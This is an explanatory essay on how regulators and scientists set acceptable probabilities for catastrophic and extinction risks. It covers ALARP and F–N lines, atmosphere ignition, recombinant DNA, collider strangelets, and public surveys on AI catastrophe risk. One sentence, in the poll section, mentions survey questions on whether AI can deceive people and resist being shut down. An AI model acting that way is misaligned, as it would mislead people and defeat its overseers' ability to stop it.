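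American rules for commercial rockets use expected harm too. They allow at most 0.0001 expected casualties among the public per launch, counting serious injuries as well as deaths, and a risk of at most one in a million to any one person. If a launch could kill all 8 billion people, the first limit would forbid it at any probability above about one in 80 trillion. British practice relies less on a single number. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, the regulator considers risks to individuals and to society, and operators must show that they could not reasonably do more to reduce them.

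### What past behaviour can justify

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to turn comparisons with existing risks into a general method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from various activities with the money people spent on them or gained from them. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as those imposed on them. He also thought the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

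The factor of 1,000 depends on whether risk is measured per year or per hour of exposure. HSE gives a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend, which is 100 times the annual limit for a person living near a plant. But the climber is exposed for only 260 hours a year, while the neighbour may be exposed for all 8,760. Per hour, the climber's risk is then about 3,400 times the limit for the neighbour.

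In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and several colleagues raised the more basic objection that past behaviour shows what people put up with, which may not be what they find acceptable. They may not have known about the danger or had an affordable way to avoid it. If a miner runs a 1-in-1,000 risk every year because the town has no other employer, that choice does not show that the risk is reasonable. People may also expect more safety as they grow richer or as engineers find cheaper ways to provide it.

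This seems right, and British practice partly reflects it. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the English south coast. The government introduced licensing for companies running such activities, although the record showed a low risk of death. HSE cites this as a case in which public concern outweighed the figures for individual risk. For extinction, past behaviour is an even weaker guide. The nearest precedent is probably nuclear weapons, which governments built without asking the rest of the world.

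### As low as reasonably practicable

A British operator who meets the upper limit must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Above that limit, the operator must act "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH is the set of rules for sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals). In the middle region, the operator must adopt every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the lowest region, following established good practice is generally enough.

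Suppose an alarm system would last 20 years and cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. On average it would prevent 0.18 deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, which makes the alarm worth £180,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it at a price of £300,000. Under ALARP the company would probably have to buy it at that price, which is less than twice the benefit, but could refuse if it cost £10 million. There is no fixed ratio at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* tells inspectors to consider the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go", so they can demand more spending where an accident could kill many people.

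ALARP can therefore be far stricter than a limit on individual risk. At £1 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive would be worth £8 billion, before any allowance for gross disproportion or future generations. Yet an annual risk of one in a million to each person is at the boundary below which HSE would usually ask for no further action.

### F–N lines

Regulators use a separate kind of limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It grew out of a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. Reactor designers had mostly planned for hypothetical accidents without estimating how likely each one was. Farmer instead drew a curve that limited how often a reactor could release a given amount of radioactive iodine and required larger releases to be rarer.

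An F–N line does the same for deaths. N is a number of deaths, and F is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Each step along either axis is a factor of ten, so on a line with a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer. The table compares two lines that both allow an accident with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years.

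| Deaths | Limit per year, slope −1 | Expected deaths per year | Limit per year, slope −2 | Expected deaths per year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

On a line with a slope of −1, frequency times deaths is the same for accidents of every size, so the limit includes no extra aversion to catastrophe. With a slope of −2, the expected deaths allowed from an accident that kills 1,000 people are only a hundredth of those allowed from one that kills ten. Weighting each accident by the square of its death toll gives the same aversion to catastrophe.

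The table treats each size of accident separately, but a real site could have accidents of every size. If a site's risks followed the slope of −1 exactly, accidents killing 10 to 100 people would cause as many expected deaths as accidents killing 1,000 to 10,000. At −2, accidents in each tenfold range would cause a tenth as many expected deaths as those in the range below it.

Both slopes have been used in practice. The Dutch guideline for sites with dangerous chemicals has a slope of −2. It allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. The American advisers who compared reactors with coal plants proposed giving less extra weight to large accidents, with a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 for early deaths, according to the NRC history. Raising the death toll to that power makes one accident that kills 1,000 people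 count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

### From 50 deaths to 8 billion

HSE sets the British limit for large accidents at a single point. It regards a risk of 50 or more deaths in one event as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a survey found that industrial sites could cause a major accident affecting people nearby. After the owners made improvements, Parliament discussed the remaining risk and ministers judged it just tolerable.

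Extending a line from this point to the whole world population means multiplying the number of deaths by 160 million. With a slope of −1, we divide the frequency by the same factor:

1/5,000 ÷ 160,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² per year.

With a slope of −2, we divide by the square of 160 million.

| Slope | Limit on killing 8 billion people, per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
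| −1.2 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0002 |
| −2 | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Even the neutral line gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year, and Kent derived a stricter limit from radiation policy, far below one in a quadrillion. A single decision with a 1% chance of killing everyone would carry as much risk as 8 billion years at the neutral line's limit. Spreading a one-off risk over later years would also go against nuclear practice. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a period of higher risk solely because it is short or because the average over a longer period looks low.

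The limit depends on the starting point as well as the slope. In its earlier document, HSE described the Canvey risk as a 1-in-5,000 annual chance of more than 1,500 casualties, which can include injuries. If we started from 1,500 deaths instead of 50, the limit for 8 billion would be 30 times looser at a slope of −1 and 900 times looser at −2. ONR's draft sets a stricter starting point for reactors, an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people. A neutral line through the 50-death Canvey point would allow ten times that frequency.

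Nobody drew these lines with extinction in mind. HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. It also covers one site at a time. Britain had about 1,400 major-hazard sites in the 2000s, and if every one had been exactly at the limit, an accident with at least 50 deaths would have happened about every three and a half years. (Estimates at the time put about 50 sites above the limit.)

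Some regulators stop lowering the allowed probability of an accident once the death toll passes a certain point. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams' 2003 guidelines kept the limit for existing dams at 1 in 100,000 a year for any accident with more than about 100 deaths, because of the limits of knowledge and dam technology. HSE similarly thought it unreasonable to make reactor owners prove that a plant could survive every imaginable natural event. A large meteorite, for example, would cause widespread destruction whatever happened to the reactor.

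A more important problem is that the neutral line ignores how benefits can grow with the number of people at risk. It holds total expected deaths at 0.01 a year, whether the hazard threatens 50 people or 8 billion. This makes sense for an oil terminal, which is no more useful when more people live next to it. But if a technology benefits everyone it endangers, the population cancels out, as it does in the break-even formula. A planner who counts only people now alive and has no aversion to catastrophe would then have reason to keep each person's risk constant, rather than total expected deaths.

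That would give a very different limit. If a machine had a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of killing everyone, no one's individual risk would exceed the British limit for members of the public. Yet expected deaths would be 800,000 a year, and the chance of extinction within a century would be about 1%. Under the American goal for accidental deaths, the limit would be about one in 2 million a year, or 4,000 expected deaths a year. The British individual limit is 80 million times looser than the neutral F–N line, and safety practice does not show which is the better model for a risk that everyone shares. The case for a limit much stricter than the individual one rests mostly on future people, whom neither model includes.

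Regulators also have a third option, which is to reject a risk outright. HSE believes society finds some risks unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". Someone who put extinction in that category would not need to extend a line, but would face the same difficulty as Taleb and colleagues, because refusing a technology can also carry a small risk of extinction.

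### Failures people could learn from

Aviation has the best evidence that its limits work. Airlines fly so many hours that officials can see whether the whole system is safe, even though nobody can test an aircraft long enough to observe a one-in-a-billion failure. The FAA has kept the figures from Concorde because aircraft designed under them have had an acceptable record. The rule against single points of failure and engineers' judgment also contributed to that record, and may have prevented more crashes than the figures did.

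Serious reactor accidents are too rare for this kind of check. Engineers instead estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and trace the combinations of failures that could release radiation. This lets them put a rough probability on an accident that has never happened, as long as there are failure records for the components. The method is much less useful for a technology whose components are new.

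The estimates can be badly wrong even for familiar machines. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared two nuclear plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. The calculated chance of an accident was at first about 13 times higher at Watts Bar, but only twice as high after engineers revised the calculations. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in use than estimated in risk assessments. HSE warned against taking a calculated chance of one in a million literally. Such a figure meant only that the danger was about a hundred times less likely than familiar ones such as death on the road. In 1992, HSE thought nobody could justify claiming that safety-critical software would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed.

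Human error is harder to estimate than mechanical failure. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, staff disabled several safety devices to carry out a test. Independent safety systems give little protection if the same people can switch them all off. HSE concluded that good design could keep human error from raising the chance of a large release more than tenfold, but admitted there was too little data to predict the worst misunderstandings.

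An error of that size would be serious, but regulators could correct it. Less than two months after Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisers recommended that it consider numerical safety goals, and they drafted the first set the following year. British reactor owners must regularly review each plant's whole safety case and include lessons from accidents elsewhere. A limit on the risk of extinction could be revised after a near miss or a smaller accident with the same cause, but not after extinction.

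## Scientists who weighed a chance of destroying the world

Scientists have occasionally had to judge a danger to the whole world with no past accidents to learn from. In the best-known cases, they asked whether their work might cause a catastrophe, decided it was safe enough, and went ahead.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In an account retold by Nautilus, Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory, later recalled J. Robert Oppenheimer telling him that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make light atoms fuse. Fusion might then spread through the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air.

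In 1959, the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton about this. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. AI Impacts multiplies this limit by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 and gets about 7,000 expected deaths.

Compton's limit was strict for a weapon that might decide the war. Someone who expected the bomb to save a million lives, and who counted only people then alive, would have broken even at a risk of about one in 2,300, nearly 150 times Compton's limit. If Compton chose the number with any care, he must have thought extinction much worse than the deaths it would cause. But Buck also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which sounds as if he would have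 accepted no risk at all.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been a probability. After the physicist H. C. Dudley retold Buck's story in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible" and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. When Kent asked him through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because Compton lived for three years after her article appeared and never corrected it, even though it made him look reckless.

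Bethe had been less blunt just after the war. Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction "very well taken", and Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". A listener could easily have taken that to mean about three in a million.

The surviving calculation supports Bethe's later view. In a report dated 1946, the year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy hot air would lose as radiation. They deliberately overstated the danger wherever they were unsure, and still found that the air would lose more energy than it gained, so any fire would go out. Kent considers this a fairly definitive refutation. But the three physicists admitted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their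 argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The figure of three in a million could not have come from this report. If energy losses are twice the gains, the air cannot ignite. The only remaining risk is that the physicists misunderstood the physics, and their calculation doesn't measure how likely that is.

By the July 1945 test, physicists were confident enough for Enrico Fermi to take joking bets on whether it would wipe out all life, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The public couldn't object because the project was secret. Hitler also heard that a bomb might turn the Earth into a glowing star, and one account describes him as "plainly not delighted", but Germany mostly gave up on a bomb for logistical reasons.

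### Rules without a number

Biologists in the 1970s had much less theory to rely on. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to bacterial DNA. They planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, until other scientists persuaded Berg that the altered bacteria might escape. In 1974 a US National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg called for a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Biologists disagreed about the danger, but AI Impacts reports that they all kept to the moratorium.

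In 1975 scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They produced rules for different kinds of experiment instead of a limit on the probability of disaster. Most research could go ahead under strict precautions, while experiments with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes remained forbidden. The National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its funding.

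Berg said in 2015 that the committee's members had really believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. Under a strict precautionary principle, that doubt might have stopped the research permanently. A short pause set the research back far less, and scientists gradually relaxed the rules as experiments proved mostly safe. They could learn from experience because an escaped germ would probably have harmed some people before it harmed everyone. Berg later thought the committee had overestimated the danger but had been sensible to be careful without data. I agree with him, since a precaution can be worth taking even if the danger turns out not to exist.

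Voluntary restraint works only if nearly everyone complies. Some astronomers want to send radio messages to possible aliens, while others fear that hostile ones might answer. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a body representing humanity should decide whether to send them, but the principle never took effect. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages, but enthusiasts sent another in 2017.

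### The collider and the Moon

The alarm over Brookhaven's collider began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter asking about black holes there. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the collider could not credibly make one, but he mentioned another speculative danger, the strangelet, which he called "not plausible". Newspapers reported the danger anyway. Before the end of the month, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, as Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes.

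A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark found in ordinary atomic nuclei. Physicists expect that any strangelet would have a positive charge, so it would repel nuclei and do no harm. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb nuclei, and keep growing. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how it might consume the Earth and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

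For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk. Small strangelets would also have to form in a collision between gold nuclei, have a negative charge and last long enough to be dangerous. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, judged each of these conditions unlikely.

They also had evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have been striking its iron-rich surface for about 5 billion years, with no atmosphere in the way. By their estimate this has caused about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei, against 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for the collider's ten-year life. The Moon is still there, so such collisions can't often produce dangerous strangelets. The revised version of their report turns this into a bound as follows:

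1. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and would probably break up before it came to rest. The physicists assumed that only a millionth as many would survive as at the collider, which leaves the equivalent of 10²² collisions.
2. One surviving strangelet would have destroyed the Moon, so the chance per collision is probably no more than about 1 in 10²².
3. The total risk from 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is then at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion.

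This version assumes that iron nuclei at fairly low energies are a reasonable substitute for gold nuclei at much higher energies. Collisions that more closely match the experiment are rarer on the Moon, so they give weaker bounds.

| Collisions on the Moon | Highest risk over ten years |
|---|---:|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, the collider's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
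| Very heavy nuclei on iron, the collider's energy | No useful bound |

Kent (2000) pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that all these bounds fail if dangerous strangelets come only from collisions between two very heavy nuclei.

Dar and De Rújula, both then at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, looked for a better match in space with their colleague Heinz. Two cosmic rays sometimes meet almost head-on, as particles do in a collider, and could leave a strangelet moving slowly enough to survive. It would eventually end up in a new star and destroy it in something like a supernova. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to be common, so the three physicists put the risk at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ if the destruction were very slow. But as Jaffe and colleagues later acknowledged, this bound fails if a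 strangelet could last long enough to start consuming a laboratory and still decay long before it reached a star.

### The withdrawn reassurances

In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the bounds from two of the less favourable comparisons with the Moon left "a comfortable margin of error". The weaker of these bounds allowed a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, or 600,000 expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive.

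Kent suspects that they had ruled out only a large risk but thought they had also ruled out a small one. They had calculated that if the collider was going to make one dangerous strangelet, the Moon should already have made about 10,000, which it could hardly have survived. If the collider had only a one-in-1,000 chance of making one, we would expect ten on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be about one in 22,000. At one in 10,000, we would expect just one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk that small.

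After Kent complained, the four physicists removed the reassuring phrases and refined their calculations. They now wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk would be acceptable, and they relied on the theoretical arguments, which they found compelling on their own. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?* quotes Jaffe as saying there are "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe.

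Kent thought the revision was an adequate response scientifically. But he understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the original.

### How Kent reached one in a quadrillion

Kent's simplest objection was that a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ still allows 120 expected deaths. He argued that a risk is negligible only if it carries far less than one expected death, which means a probability far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it, so Kent's test is whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was that high. If we wouldn't, we need some other argument first, and he left open whether the theoretical arguments were good enough.

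His stricter limit comes from British policy on radioactive waste. He gives few of the intermediate steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. The policy calls for reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it is below one in a million a year.
2. A typical accident of the kind it covers would kill fewer than ten people, and Kent uses five.
3. This corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.
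4. Killing all 6 billion people would cause the same expected deaths at a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year. Kent rounds this to 10⁻¹⁵.
5. Society may judge the loss of everyone to be worse than the same number of separate deaths, so the limit should be far below 10⁻¹⁵.
6. Kent also counts about 10¹⁷ future lives, as in Parfit's billion-year future. That is roughly 10 million times the number of people now alive, so the limit falls to 10⁻²².

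The table shows what happens to the limit, before Kent's rounding, if we change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Limit per year |
|---|---:|
| Kent's figures, counting people now alive | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Use the policy's upper limit of one in 100,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The waste accident kills 300 people | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Limit each person's risk, not total deaths | 10⁻⁶ |
| Count future people for a billion years | 8 × 10⁻²³ |
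| Count future people, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The choice between limiting each person's risk and limiting total deaths matters most, at least if we count only people now alive. The waste policy limits each person's risk, but Kent converts it into a limit on total deaths, which makes it more than a billion times stricter. As with F–N lines, this conversion seems fair for a hazard that gives most people no direct benefit, such as a collider, but the policy doesn't require it.

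The 10⁻²² limit depends just as heavily on humanity facing little risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk were 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last only about 1,000 years, and counting future people would make the limit 10 times stricter instead of 10 million times.

Kent also concedes that leaving out benefits may make his limit too strict. Suppose the collider had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a discovery that saved a million lives. That would save one life on average, enough to offset a risk of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of killing everyone, counting only people now alive. Kent's limit would allow a risk of only 10⁻¹⁴ over ten years. But nobody knows the real chance of such a discovery, and research can also lead to discoveries that kill people.

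Another objection is that such strict limits would stop too much research. Kent replied that Brookhaven had not tried very hard to lower its bounds on the risk. He argued that more theoretical work, perhaps with small trial experiments before the full one, could have lowered them substantially, though it would have delayed the experiment somewhat.

Several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent puts the asteroid risk at roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year, and the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is within that range. Kent doubted that an unavoidable danger could justify an avoidable one. We would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year just because far more die of natural causes. Asteroids are also a poor example of an unavoidable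 danger, since people may learn to deflect them.

### The same question at CERN

CERN was already building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times the energy of Brookhaven's gold. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin from supernovae would be about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC, which would weaken a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about one in 1,000. They suggested looking for better astronomical limits or relying more on theory. For example, if iron nuclei produced strangelets as readily as lead, the margin would be about 100 billion times larger.

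Calogero (2001) reports in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* that CERN's director general appointed a committee to study this risk. CERN published a safety review in 2003 and an update in 2008, shortly before the LHC started. The reviewers found no danger, and by 2008 they could also draw on several years of results from Brookhaven.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used in 1999 to dismiss the danger from black holes. The 2008 reviewers addressed that danger partly by pointing out that very dense stars still exist, although they would have trapped any dangerous black holes made by cosmic rays. Like Jaffe and colleagues, the reviewers argued that a disaster would not happen and did not say what probability of one would be acceptable.

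### What survival can prove

We can study these decisions only because the world survived them. If three projects had each carried a 10% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all three would have been 73%. Yet anyone alive to study them afterwards would have found three successes, just as if the risk had been zero.

The same difficulty affects one of the collider arguments. Physicists had asked whether a collision could make empty space change into a different state, destroying everything as the change spread at the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues reported that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, which bounded the risk at 2 × 10⁻³⁶. AI Impacts is sceptical, because if one of those collisions had caused the change, nobody would be here to notice. The supernova argument avoids this problem, because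 astronomers would survive the explosion of a distant star and could observe it. The safety record of recombinant DNA also counts as evidence, because most accidents would have left survivors.

Most of the people who judged these risks had a stake in the answer. Compton was helping to build the bomb. Brookhaven's director chose the collider's reviewers. About two months before they finished, the laboratory had announced that there was "no chance" of disaster (Physics World, *Newspaper heightens collider fears*, 1999). According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a delay could also have benefited CERN, a rival laboratory. Having a stake doesn't always make people reckless, since the biologists halted their own experiments. It also doesn't mean the physicists were wrong. Calogero was not seriously worried about the collider, but he found that most colleagues he talked to cared more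 about public relations than about complete objectivity.

Kent wanted acceptable limits agreed well before anyone proposed a risky experiment, in debates that included experts with no stake in it. Both he and Calogero also recommended appointing two teams, one to argue that the experiment was safe and the other to challenge that argument. Calogero gives an example of a mistake the second team might catch. An eminent colleague had proposed multiplying the small probabilities from the theoretical arguments by the one from cosmic rays, as if they were the chances of separate events that all had to happen for a disaster to occur. Calogero compared this to drawing from a box that holds one black ball and one white. Theory and past draws both suggest that the chance of drawing black is one half, and it would be wrong to multiply the two estimates and conclude that it is one quarter.

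## Surveys and experiments on the risks people accept

Haggstrom predicted that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a 1,000-year life. In a 2025 University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, about half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI that solved climate change and lengthened lives by 20 years (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Haggstrom may have overestimated people's caution, since only about half refused even though the benefit was much smaller than the one he described. But that half was still far more cautious than the patient in the break-even calculation, who could accept a 33% risk of death for the same 20 years.

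Someone who judges a gamble by its average result should refuse a 1% risk of disaster only if the disaster would be at least 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. Even if the 20 years were the only benefit, the loss would have to equal 1,980 years of life, about 50 times what a person with 40 years left could lose. Some respondents may have been thinking of later generations, and others may have distrusted the offer. Only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe, and anyone who doubts they would get the 20 years has good reason to refuse. Noetel doesn't say how many deaths would count as a catastrophe, and respondents who pictured something milder than extinction were being even more cautious.

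About 80% of respondents would support a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Bostrom calculates that, for people now alive, a cut of 4.5 percentage points justifies a delay of less than six years. But he assumes that a successful launch would give everyone vastly longer lives, which few respondents can have expected. Respondents who supported a delay also may not have found the remaining 0.5% risk acceptable.

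Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flights, the strictest standard in the survey. Commercial flights carry a one-in-30-million risk of death per flight and kill about 150 people a year. This standard is hard to turn into a limit for AI because nobody knows what corresponds to a flight. If AI may cause 150 expected deaths a year, the limit on the probability that it kills all 8 billion people is about one in 53 million a year. If AI may expose each person to the same risk as taking ten flights a year, the limit is one in 3 million a year. Most respondents probably meant only that AI should be very safe.

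A 1% risk is 300,000 times the risk of a flight. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe. These respondents may have been inconsistent, or the promised benefits may have changed their minds.

### A campaign group's poll

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe, including 30% who chose "never". Another 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The pollsters asked how likely advanced AI was to cause harm, but not how sure of its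 safety people would need to be, so a respondent who wanted confirmation could have meant anything from 90% confidence to near certainty.

Before asking for opinions, the pollsters told people that proponents of the technology expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought AI might go from expert-level to superhuman within months or weeks. This description gave both sides, but people who had rarely thought about the subject would have relied on it heavily.

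Two-thirds of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23% called it a bad reason. Some of the 23% probably considered extinction too unlikely to matter, and others may have misread the scale, which ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad". Few can have thought extinction unimportant. Among people who scored highly on a test of what AI can already do, 79% called extinction a good reason, against 48% of low scorers. But the test included questions about whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who already feared AI had an advantage.

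A poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that doesn't campaign on AI, had a similar result. It found that 64% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, 12 points more than in 2024. This quick change suggests that a risk limit based on one year's poll could soon be out of date.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit expected most people to see a war that kills 99% of people as closer to extinction than to peace. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, as part of a set of studies with 2,507 British and American participants. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% rather than 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible.

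Most people judged the outcomes as Parfit predicted. Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% of people dying to 100% was the larger one. The researchers gave other randomly chosen groups different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
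| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would enjoy a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Each person read a randomly assigned version, so the wording must explain most of these differences, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. People seem to think first of the victims, and many consider later generations only when somebody mentions them. Schubert and colleagues therefore doubt that the 23% represents people's considered views. But the reminder was only a few sentences long and told people what to think about, so the 50% isn't obviously a better measure.

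The majority answer implies a rough upper limit on how much people value the future. With 8 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion more. If people still judge the first loss to be worse, the loss of all future generations must count for less than 4.8 billion deaths. Extinction would then be at most 1.6 times as bad as the deaths it causes, if we ignore what survivors of the first catastrophe would suffer. For a gamble that adds 20 years or takes away 40, this would lower the break-even risk only from 33% to 24%.

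That is hard to reconcile with the Australians who refused a 1% risk. The two surveys questioned different people, but the level of concern for future generations that Schubert and colleagues found could explain only a small part of such a refusal. It seems more likely to come from distrust, a dislike of gambling with other people's lives, or a simple feeling that 1% is too high.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, asked how much priority preventing extinction should have. Across five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants thought it deserved far more resources than it gets. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants thought it would have to be about 30% for prevention to be the highest priority.

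This doesn't show that people find a 30% risk acceptable, because they can demand action on a danger without putting it ahead of everything else. Still, a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, and people who thought in terms of expected deaths would surely have put it near the top of their list. Coleman and colleagues also found that reasoned arguments did little to change these priorities. Apparently, a reminder can convince people that extinction is uniquely bad more easily than an argument can convince them to prioritize it over other social problems.

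### Risking death for a cure

Some people with HIV say they would risk death for a cure, even though those on effective treatment can expect to live almost as long as anyone else. In *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV*, Murray, Kratka and colleagues (2019) asked 200 patients at two Boston hospitals about a treatment that would kill some patients and cure the rest. At a 1% risk of death, 73% said they would definitely or probably take it, and 26% said so even at a 99% risk. When asked for the largest risk they would accept, 18% said zero, the median answer was 10%, and about a quarter named a risk above 50%.

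Health economists call this kind of question a standard gamble and use it to measure how bad an illness is. On a scale where 0 is equivalent to death and 100 is the best health for someone of their age, patients expected on average to be at 78 in five years with their present treatment and at 89 if cured. Someone who took those figures literally would accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 78/89, or about 12%, for a cure, which is close to the median answer. The match may be a coincidence, because patients who expected a cure to help them more were not significantly more willing to risk death. Of the 179 who named a maximum risk, 24 contradicted their earlier answers.

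Some of the same researchers interviewed 22 other people with HIV in North Carolina and Washington, DC, to find out what such answers mean. Six said they would accept a 99% or 100% risk of death, according to aidsmap's *I’m prepared to die to be cured of HIV*. Most of the six imagined giving their lives to research that would cure other people. One said, "I would volunteer to be the one to die if 99 could be cured." But the treatment the interviewers described to 12 of the 22 already worked, so nobody's death would have helped to discover it.

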